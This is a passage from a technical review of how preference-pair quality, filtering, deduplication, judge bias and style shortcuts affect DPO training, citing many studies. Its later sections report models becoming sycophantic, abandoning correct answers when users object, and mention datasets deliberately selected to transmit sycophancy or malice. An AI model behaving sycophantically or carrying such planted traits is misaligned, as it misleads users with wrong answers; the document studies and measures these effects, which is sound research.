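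Training therefore favours responses that appear more often as chosen than as rejected. Replacing bad rejected responses with even worse ones changes little if both kinds are almost never chosen, because the ratio of chosen to rejected appearances stays about the same for the responses that are chosen.

If beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_c$. The model then learns to reproduce the chosen responses and can do no better. With a more typical beta of 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has its probability multiplied by 1,024 instead of 2, before rescaling. The optimum then favours such responses much more strongly than the chosen data does, so the quality of the chosen responses does not strictly limit the model's.

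To test the theory, Pan and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter reward model rank five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on different combinations of these responses, using the same prompts each time, and averaged the results over three runs. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates below are length-adjusted.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K |
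|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6% | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 76.5 | 79.3 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. Scores on both AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval rose at every step as the rejected response got worse on this dataset, although Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend for rejected responses. There was no clear trend on a smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts.

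Improving the chosen response also widens the score gap, so further datasets varied each separately. With the gap held at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, raising the average chosen score by 2.2 points increased the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points increased it only from 31.6% to 33.0%. Per point of reward, raising the chosen score improved the win rate about 4.5 times as much as widening the gap.

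In another of their results, mixing in on-policy rejected responses, at 10% of the data, raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% while the average chosen score stayed the same. That is a bigger gain than any in the table from making the rejected responses worse, so the source of a rejected response may matter more than how bad it is.

The Olmo 3 team's gains from worse rejected responses are compatible with these results, since they were also modest.

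Results with delta pairs are harder to reconcile with the theory. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO behaves almost like SFT on the chosen responses when those responses are fixed, the rejected ones come from the current model and beta is small. In their experiments, the two methods had similar win rates, 37.6% for this form of DPO and 35.8% for SFT. Yet Olmo 3's reasoning model got worse after SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B and improved after DPO with such responses as chosen and weaker ones as rejected.

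The two models probably differed in how much they could still learn from imitation. SFT on the best responses raised the win rate of Pan and colleagues' model from 12.7% to 35.8%, while Olmo 3's model had no such gains left. The theorem also doesn't cover delta pairs, whose rejected responses come from a fixed weaker model.

A filter based on the quality of the chosen response could therefore remove useful delta pairs. fDPO would probably have discarded many of the pairs that improved OLMo 2, because their responses came from models smaller than the one being trained.

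### Rechecking labels with a reward model

A quality filter can leave a wrong label in place if both responses are good. Djuhera and colleagues used a reward model to recheck the labels in five public datasets. In four of the datasets, the model's scores matched only 70 to 80% of the labels. The match rate was higher in the fifth, which contains only code, perhaps because coding errors are easier to spot.

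When a reward model disagrees with a label, the label may still be correct, because reward models also make mistakes. Suppose the labels and the reward model are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent. They will agree on 74.5% of pairs, and 97% of the labels they agree on will be correct. Keeping only those pairs removes most of the wrong labels, but half of the discarded pairs were labelled correctly. If the labels and the reward model share the same mistakes, for example by favouring long responses, the filter leaves those mistakes in the data.

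To build their mixture, UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues combined this check with other signals. A pair initially had to meet all of these conditions:

- A language model rated the prompt good or excellent, and harder than "very easy".
- The reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one.
- The chosen response's reward was above the bottom quarter for its dataset, or in the top fifth for the code dataset.

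They also removed duplicates, since the Tülu 3 data overlaps heavily with UltraFeedback. The table gives average scores over 14 benchmarks for two models that had gone through the same SFT stage.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 mixture | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

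The 170,000-pair version barely improved the Llama model's average and lowered its scores on instruction-following and code. The filters had changed the mix of tasks. By one count, information-seeking prompts fell from 49% of the data to 29%. Djuhera and colleagues responded by adding 17,000 maths and code pairs, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs whose prompts only had to be of average quality.

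The final mixture, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 mixture, and average scores were 1.1 to 2.5 points higher with it for all eight models tested. But Djuhera and colleagues revised the recipe after seeing results on the same benchmarks they reported, so part of the gain may be specific to those tests. UltraMix also draws on sources outside the Tülu 3 data. Training on a random 190,000 pairs from all five datasets would show how much of the improvement came from the filters.

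### Agreement among evaluators

Another approach scores each response in several ways and keeps it only if the scores agree. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write four responses to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of Qwen3 8B scored every response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could subtract up to 0.15 from each score.

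A response counted as good if all three scores were at least 7, and as bad if all three were at most 4. The three scores also had to be close together. Only 1,871 of the 54,236 responses (3.45%) qualified.

The main experiments used KTO, a loss that learns from individual responses marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs. Training on the selected responses gave a score of 7.50 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.10 for a random set of the same size and 7.41 before training. The comparison with the random set supports the filter, but the improvement over the original model is small. With a stronger Llama model, training on the selected data lowered the score slightly, from 7.85 to 7.80.

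The evidence for DPO is weaker. Only 614 prompts had both a good and a bad response, which gave 742 pairs. DPO on those pairs scored 7.35, better than the 7.08 from 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs but below the untrained model. The datasets also differed in size and response source, so the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect.

Yao and colleagues repeated the selection with different evaluators and instructions. In this table, overlap means agreement with the original selection.

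| Evaluator | Overlap | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, original instructions | 100% | 7.50 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, reworded instructions | 84.7% | 7.47 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, stricter on factuality | 82.1% | 7.48 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.8% | 7.46 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4% | 7.45 | 56.6 |

The scores hardly changed, so the method does not depend on one particular evaluator. However, the selections overlapped by 71%, while two unrelated selections would overlap by only 3 or 4%, because the filter keeps about one response in 29. The evaluators' criteria for a good response were largely the same, so this test can't reveal a bias they all share.

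### A filter that uses gradients

A label check can also work without an outside judge. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* looks for pairs that would push the model in a different direction from the rest of the batch. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss on pair $j$, and the batch contains $b$ pairs, the better of its two versions gives that pair a score of

$$I_j=\frac{1}{b-1}\sum_{i\ne j} g_i^{\top}g_j$$

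A negative score means that the pair's gradient points against the combined gradient of the others. The method leaves such pairs out of the update, so there is no filtering rate to choose.

The other version includes the pair's own gradient in the average, which can keep a bad pair in the batch. Suppose nine pairs have the gradient (1, 0) and a tenth has (−1, 10). The tenth pair scores 9.2 and stays in the batch if its own gradient is included in the average, but it scores −1 and is dropped if the average covers only the other nine.

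The researchers tested the filter by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback. They corrupted 20% or 40% of the training pairs by swapping in responses from other prompts and reversing labels. The table gives accuracy on clean test pairs at the end of training.

| Method | No added corruption | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.9% | 50.1% | 43.0% |
| Drop a random 10% | 54.2% | 50.2% | 43.3% |
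| Drop 10% by implicit margin | 56.5% | 54.4% | 48.6% |
| Gradient filter | 56.8% | 55.4% | 52.0% |

The gradient filter helped most when the data was most corrupted. At the end of training, its advantage over the implicit-margin filter was statistically significant only with 40% corruption. Even then, the filtered model did little better than guessing, so the filter prevented harm but the model learned little about the true preferences.

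The results also bear on overfitting. Without added corruption, ordinary DPO averaged 56.1% accuracy over the whole run but finished at 53.9%, so its accuracy declined late in training. The filtered run averaged 57.2% and finished at 56.8%.

The method relies on most pairs in a batch having gradients that point in a useful direction. That is reasonable for scattered errors, but it could fail when most pairs share a bias. If the longer response wins most comparisons, the gradients of pairs that favour the shorter one may conflict with the rest of the batch. Removing those pairs would strengthen the model's tendency to favour length over quality. The artificial corruption in this experiment doesn't test for that problem.

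### Judging a prompt by its responses

Sometimes the fault lies in the prompt. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, start from the idea that unclear or contradictory prompts lead to responses that are poor and vary widely, because the model has to guess what the user meant. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), pairs the best response with the worst and drops the whole prompt in any of these cases:

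- The rejected response has a low reward.
- The rejected response is short.
- The gap between the two rewards is large.

They chose the thresholds by testing each measure separately and then tuning all three together. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reuses the rules and publishes its thresholds. The rejected response must have a reward of at least −1 and a length of at least 1,878 (presumably characters), and the reward gap can be at most 1. The reward limits apply only to the reward model used. In the invented record, the worst response is short and scores 3 points below the best, so a filter like this would probably drop the prompt.

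Yu and colleagues applied RIP to about 190,000 WildChat prompts, each with 64 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. DPO on the filtered data gave a length-adjusted win rate of 57.8% on AlpacaEval 2, 9.4 points higher than with unfiltered prompts. RIP also beat unfiltered data at every dataset size they tried, so having fewer pairs does not fully explain the gain. Early stopping on a validation set reduced the risk that the unfiltered runs scored worse because they had trained for too long.

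In the headline result, a 70-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score rises from 67.5 before DPO to 82.9 after DPO with the filter, so the increase combines the effects of both.

Bad prompts may not have been the whole problem. Using the worst of 64 responses as the rejected one is an extreme choice, of the kind that lowered performance in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. RIP removes prompts with very poor rejected responses, so it also removes the pairs that this effect would damage most. Training on the discarded prompts with less extreme rejected responses would show whether the prompts themselves are unusable.

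Clear prompts may also make up a larger share of benchmarks than of actual use. Real users sent the confusing prompts that RIP discards from WildChat. A chatbot still needs to handle such prompts well, for instance by asking what the user meant, and a benchmark of well-formed questions would not test whether it had lost that ability.

*AIR* reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how much scores vary within each prompt. It scored five responses per prompt from 0 to 9 and grouped the prompts by variance (up to 1.5, 1.5 to 3, and above 3). The low-variance prompts gave the best results on every benchmark, with advantages of 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. Every experiment made one pass over 30,000 pairs, so dataset size can't explain the difference.

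Responses with low score variance can still differ enough to form a preference pair. Scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 6 have a variance of 1.04, yet the best and worst differ by 3 points, which is within the range that AIR recommends for a pair. Scores of 9, 9, 8, 8 and 2 have a variance of 6.96, mostly because of the 2. The variance rule tends to remove prompts on which some model did very badly, much as RIP does. It may also favour prompts on which every model did well, since scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary. Some of the rule's benefit could therefore come from higher-quality chosen responses.

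*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* instead recommends keeping the prompts on which preferences vary most. It measures variation in the probability that one response beats another, while AIR measures variation in raw scores across responses from different models. A prompt can rank differently on the two measures, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but "low variance" isn't a reliable general rule for choosing prompts.

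### Duplicates and leaked test questions

The simplest form of deduplication removes prompts that match exactly, but real data often repeats a template with small changes. Yu and colleagues removed about 70,000 WildChat prompts that began with the same instructions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. These would otherwise have made up more than a quarter of the English-language pool.

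Yu and colleagues kept a new synthetic prompt only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing prompt was below 0.7. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Deduplicating by prompt alone keeps only one pair per prompt, even when the responses differ, while deduplicating by the prompt and both responses removes only repeated pairs. None of the experiments above measures deduplication separately, so its expected effect on DPO is reasonable but unconfirmed.

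Finding test questions in the training data requires a separate check because the two copies are in different datasets. Olmo 3, like Tülu 3, looked for 8-grams (sequences of eight consecutive tokens) that appear in both.

Light paraphrasing can get a training prompt past the Tülu 3 rule. Suppose a prompt copies a 40-token test question but changes the 20th token. Shared 8-grams still cover the other 39 tokens, well over the half that the rule requires, so the rule flags the prompt. If every eighth token is changed instead, only five tokens differ, but the two texts share no 8-gram and the rule misses the prompt.

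Leaked questions are a particular problem in research on overfitting because they make memorisation look like generalisation. A benchmark is supposed to measure how well a model handles new prompts. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 500 questions are in the training data, and the model answers all of those correctly but only 60% of the rest. It scores 64%, and readers can't tell from the score alone that the extra 4 points came from memorisation.

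Leaked test questions can also reverse the conclusions of an experiment. More passes over the training data make memorisation more likely, so the benchmark score may keep rising while performance on new questions falls. A prompt filter can produce a similar false gain if it selects for clear, self-contained questions. Test questions tend to be written that way, so the filtered dataset could contain a larger share of leaked ones than a random subset of equal size. Developers should remove test questions before they compare filters, not only when they prepare the final dataset.

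### Selecting for the judge's taste

Most of these filters rely on a model's scores, and strict selection favours responses that the model overrates. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed. For a response that scores $s$ points above average, the expected quality above average is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,s$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of quality and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better, and the other 2 points are error. When the errors follow a pattern, such as a liking for confident language or headings, DPO can teach that pattern to the model.

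fDPO filters the data repeatedly during training, and the filter caught a smaller share of the remaining low-quality pairs as training went on. Morimura and colleagues attribute this to persistent errors in the reward model, since chosen responses that it overrates can pass each round of filtering and make up a growing share of the data.

The choice of rubric can also affect what the model learns. The model that Yao and colleagues trained on agreed responses scored 5.70 on the maths part of MT-Bench, down from 6.45 before training. They suggest the conciseness evaluator may have penalised long derivations. Ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the score further, to 4.70, so the rubric is at most part of the explanation.

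A judge that scores higher on a standard test may not produce better labels for DPO. AIR compared a reward model that scored 94.3 on RewardBench, a test of how well judges pick the better response, with a general Llama model that scored 84.0. Labels from the Llama model led to better DPO results on all the benchmarks used, by 1.4 points on average.

In results from Pan and colleagues, the gain from better chosen responses depended heavily on the evaluation. Replacing low-quality chosen responses with the best ones added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges the answers. It added only about 1 point each on IFEval and GSM8K, where software can check whether an answer follows the instructions or reaches the correct number. Those two tests may respond less to this kind of training, but some of the AlpacaEval gain could also arise because the reward model and the judge favour similar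 answers.

Using different judges for filtering and evaluation reduces this risk. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 compare their model with one trained using SimPO. Their model's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.3 percentage points with GPT-4o as the judge and 24.1 with Claude, so the preference was not limited to Qwen, the model family used for filtering. Language models could still share this preference, and detecting that would require human ratings or tests with objective answers.

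## Unintended traits learned from filtered data

A dataset can pass nearly every filter described so far and still teach a model traits its developers did not intend. Length limits, score gaps, quality thresholds and label checks apply to one pair or one prompt at a time. In DPO, however, a model learns from consistent differences between the chosen and rejected responses, and these can recur across a whole dataset yet be too small to notice in any one pair.

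Suppose that 55% of chosen responses and 45% of rejected ones begin by restating the question. If the two responses are independent, only the chosen one does so in 30% of pairs, and only the rejected one in 20%. A reader who inspects pairs one by one sees nothing odd. But the 30% push the model towards restating the question, and the 20% only partly offset this. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, the 10-point gap is about 45 times its standard error, so the training signal is very consistent.

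*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) describes two ways DPO can pick up such a feature. The feature may be more common in the chosen responses, as in this example. It may also gain weight by varying together with a real difference in quality, even if it is equally common in chosen and rejected responses. Adding more pairs from the same source removes neither problem, because both are properties of the source. The paper's proof covers models that score responses with a weighted sum of fixed features, which are much simpler than language models.

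### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

The best-documented case in a real training recipe is sycophancy, which here means abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, that all 49 models in the study answered correctly at first. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over the 11 objections.

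The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 instruct model, starting from its SFT checkpoint.

| Further training | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on the full Olmo 3 mixture | 31.6% |
| DPO on the judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on delta pairs only (Qwen3 32B chosen, 0.6B rejected) | 38.1% |
| DPO on the same delta pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT on the mixture's chosen responses | 21.3% |

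The pairs contain almost no examples of the behaviour. Only 4% are multi-turn conversations. The user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs, none of which shows a model giving way. A language model judged every pair and classed 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's position. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. A filter for visible sycophancy would have found little to remove, and in most of the visible cases the sycophantic response was already labelled as rejected.

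Blank and colleagues trace the sycophancy to the models that wrote the responses. Qwen3 32B was sycophantic in 13.6% of cases and Qwen3 0.6B in 0.6%. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the larger model's responses from the smaller model's, which could explain how the trained model became far more sycophantic than either. Training with six other losses that contrast good and bad responses produced sycophancy rates from 32.4% to 44.5%. One of these losses was IPO, so a finite target for the margin did not prevent the effect.

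To test the explanation, they trained 15 more models on responses from various pairs of Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models. $\ln(s_c/s_r)$ accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy rates, where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the rates of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses. The OLMo 2 pairings suggest that size alone is not the cause. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model is more sycophantic than the 32-billion one, and training with its responses as chosen and the larger model's as rejected gave a rate of 17.9%, compared with 11.9% when the two were swapped.

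The correlation depends heavily on Qwen3 0.6B, however. Without the six pairings that include this model, the figure calculated from the published rates is only about 20% for the other ten. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, yet choosing the 14B model's responses over the 4B model's raised the sycophancy rate to 24.5%, and doing the reverse lowered it to 6.6%. Some other difference between strong and weak models probably also affects sycophancy.

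The effect may be closer to a readiness to revise an answer under pressure than to general deference. Blank and colleagues tried six further objections, each of which named a specific wrong option. The Olmo 3 SFT model already gave way to these 97.5% of the time, so the rate had little room to rise. For Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model, the rate fell from 71.4% to 59.7% after training on delta pairs.

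### Why filtering failed and what did help

Blank and colleagues tried to find the responsible pairs using probe-based data attribution. This method measures the average change in the model's internal activations on the test questions between the SFT and DPO checkpoints. It then compares that change with the difference in activations between each pair's chosen and rejected responses, and removes the pairs whose difference is closest to it in direction. Removing up to 60,000 pairs had little effect. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs with the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, so the method can work when a behaviour comes from a limited set of pairs.

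Another method, logit-linear selection, scores a pair by how much an instruction increases the model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. In this case, the instruction told the model to change its answer when someone disputed it. With Olmo 3's training settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring delta pairs produced no more sycophancy than training on a random 25,000, and removing the highest-scoring pairs from the data did not reduce sycophancy.

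Random subsets of the delta pairs gave these results:

| Delta pairs | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Sycophancy grew with the amount of data, much as the model's accuracy on the preference labels did. A larger subset also means more updates, so either the extra data or the extra updates could be responsible. In both cases, a filter would reduce sycophancy mainly by reducing how much the model learns from the pairs.

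Changing the source of the responses worked better. The judged half of the Olmo 3 data, which draws on 23 models, raised the sycophancy rate by about a third as much as the delta half. Tülu 3 allows a closer comparison because the prompts and starting model stayed the same. DPO on its original judged pairs lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, whereas DPO on responses from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised it to 27.0%. The two sets of pairs differ in both the range of models and the use of a judge, so the comparison can't show which matters more.

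Reversing the labels also removed the sycophancy, but it is not a remedy because accuracy on the full MMLU test fell from 56.3% to 39.3%. The drop was partly due to the model often reaching the short limit on answer length before naming an option.

### Pairs from only two generators

The same weakness can harm ordinary performance. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* gives a formula for how well a feature predicts the label when the same two models write every pair. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, a classifier that sees only that feature can reach an accuracy of

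$$\text{Acc}=\frac12+\frac12\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert$$

The habit of restating the question identifies the chosen response with 55% accuracy, however many pairs the dataset contains. An average over the whole dataset can hide a stronger link between a trait and the chosen response. Suppose the chosen model uses bullet points in 80% of chat answers and 20% of maths answers, while the rejected model uses them in 40% and 60%. If the dataset is half chat and half maths, both models use bullet points half the time, and the overall accuracy is 50%. Within each domain the accuracy is 70%, and a language model can easily tell a maths prompt from a chat prompt.

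The table compares OLMo 2's original preference data with versions whose responses came from five pairs of models. The last column gives the average change in benchmark score over the four models trained on every version.

| Source of the responses | Chosen response longer | Median difference (characters) | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture, with a judge | 55.25% | 64 | +2.5 |
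| Qwen3 4B and 0.6B | 81.66% | 510 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 81.49% | 524 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 86.96% | 723 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B and 1B | 47.72% | 0 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B and 1B | 43.84% | −8 | +1.0 |

The OLMo 2 pairings had no overall length bias for a filter to correct, but they still did much worse than the original data.

Style may explain the poor scores. The researchers described answers to GSM8K maths problems by 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers, and trained a simple classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It scored 83% on an OLMo 2 pairing with little length bias and 100% on a more extreme pairing, where chance is 50%. During DPO, models also ordered the training pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often with two generators than with the original mixture, without a matching gain on benchmarks.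 Both results are consistent with models using style as a shortcut, but they do not prove that style caused the poor scores, since nobody removed the style differences and trained again.

To widen the range of generators, the researchers sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score. They paired responses from different tiers and always used the one from the higher tier as the preferred response.

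| Model trained | Average of the two-generator datasets | Nine generators | Original mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Three of the four models improved, but none came close to the original mixture. The gains were uneven. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points on instruction-following but lost 3.1 on GSM8K and 2.7 on a coding test. The tier system may explain part of the remaining gap. A model that could recognise which two generators wrote a pair could still predict the label every time, because the higher tier is always preferred, whereas a judge sometimes prefers the weaker model's response.

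### Reversing the pairs that differ only in style

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) try to cancel a style difference without removing any pairs. They first trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles and stories. They then built preference pairs in which the chosen answer was a prepared one and the rejected answer was the model's own. A judge with access to the source text found that about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct. In those pairs, DPO penalises correct knowledge because it is expressed in the rejected style.

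Their method reverses the label on these pairs and gives them a weight of

$$w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. If $p$ is one third, $w$ is one half. The wrong-answer pairs then push towards the prepared style with a total strength of $1/3$, and the reversed pairs push against it with a strength of $2/3\times1/2$, which is also $1/3$. The cancellation is exact only at the first update, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair.

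The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the texts, which the model had to answer from memory. All DPO runs used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$.

| Training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.21% | – |
| DPO on all pairs | 56.01% | 54.64% |
| DPO on pairs with a wrong rejected answer | 56.13% | 55.64% |
| SamPO | 57.32% | 57.32% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.17% | 57.98% |

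The third row shows an ordinary filter, which produced no improvement. It removes pairs whose rejected answer is correct, but the style difference remains in all the other pairs.

SamPO's length correction helped because the rejected answers were longer in at least 98% of pairs. But it does not correct for differences in wording and format, and it still treats correct answers as rejected. After training, the SamPO model gave two-word answers. The style-debiased model wrote about 200 words on average and usually recalled the relevant part of the story before answering, so some of its advantage may come from reasoning first. Its answers also grew longer during training, so style did not stay neutral.

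The advantage depends on stopping training at the right time. Over three random seeds, style-debiased DPO averaged 58.55% at its best checkpoints but 56.83% at the end, slightly below the final result of the single SamPO run. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, accuracy fell by about 6 points late in training for both style-debiased and ordinary DPO. Halving the learning rate cut the fall to between 1 and 1.5 points. Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute the fall to over-optimisation, though each run made only one pass over the training data. The share of the style-debiased model's answers that ran to the length limit, often repeating a sentence, also rose from 2.8% at the best checkpoint to 14% at the end.

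Stronger evidence for reversing labels comes from a test on facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year.

| Model | Rejected answers that were correct | Before DPO | DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 27% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Ordinary DPO did the most damage when most of the rejected answers were correct, and almost no damage when few of them were. Each result comes from a single seed.

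### Signals in the opening of a response

Some of what DPO learns may depend on only the first part of each response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in every pair to the same fraction of their length and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the shortened pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Share of each response kept | Win rate |
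|---|---|
| Before DPO | 21.45% |
| 100% | 24.90% |
| 50% | 25.19% |
| 40% | 24.85% |
| 33% | 23.51% |
| 25% | 21.13% |

Using half of each response gave the full benefit, but using a quarter gave none. Reward models showed a similar pattern, although the effect varied by task. On one dataset, cutting the responses in half raised accuracy on reasoning comparisons from 70% to 78% but lowered it on chat comparisons from 81% to 73%. A separate DPO model also differed most from its reference model in the first tokens of an answer.

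The opening of a response can show its real quality, for example when it states a wrong answer, but it can also show the generator's habits. Cutting both responses by the same fraction preserves the ratio of their lengths, so a model can still learn to use length as a shortcut. Blank and colleagues found that on Tülu 2.5, an older preference dataset, logit-linear selection produced a more sycophantic model than random selection, even though training used only the first 20 tokens of each response. Qi and colleagues warn that a model can match full-data results on a benchmark without having learned what people value in a complete answer.

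### Checking a whole dataset

The simplest dataset-wide check is to count how often each suspected bias appears in the chosen and rejected responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for 2,500 pairs from a widely used preference dataset and found that several of the biases were more common in the chosen responses.

A more general check is to predict the label from surface features alone. A developer can train a small classifier on length, formatting and opening words, keeping all pairs from one prompt on the same side of the train–test split, and compare the classifier's accuracy in each domain with the 50% expected from chance. It also helps to predict which model wrote each response. *Style over Substance* (2026) audits a benchmark of preferences between descriptions of emotions in videos. A classifier given only the set of words in each description identified the model that wrote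 it 99.5% of the time, and the labels strongly favoured some models over others.

High accuracy on such a check doesn't prove that the data is harmful, since better maths answers may contain more working. Developers who suspect a shortcut can add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in style, with the chosen label assigned at random. The best margin on a tie is zero, as it is when judges split evenly. Moya and colleagues find that the most useful ties are those on which the model already has a large margin in either direction, and that selecting them reduces reliance on the shortcut by a similar amount with fewer ties than random selection.

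*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents a newer method that needs no list of suspected features. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for a written instruction that lowers the DPO loss on the dataset. The instruction serves as a readable summary of what the data teaches. Hu et al. tested the method on sets of about 25,000 preference pairs, chosen by logit-linear selection to transmit sycophancy or malice. For almost all of the five models, at least one of three searches produced an instruction from which another language model could usually identify the trait. Searches on random pairs almost always produced generic instructions. Apart from the random pairs, all of the datasets were built to carry a trait, and a single instruction may capture only the strongest trait in a dataset.

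Passing any of these checks does not prove that the data is free of unintended traits. A classifier that scores 50% rules out only the features it was given and the combinations it can represent. In the Olmo 3 data, agreement with the user was almost equally common in chosen and rejected responses, so a check for that feature would have found almost no difference, yet DPO on the delta pairs tripled the sycophancy rate. Developers therefore also need to test the trained model's behaviour, and a small pilot run may not be enough. Training on 10,000 delta pairs raised the rate by less than 2 points, while training on all 125,000 raised it by more than 25.
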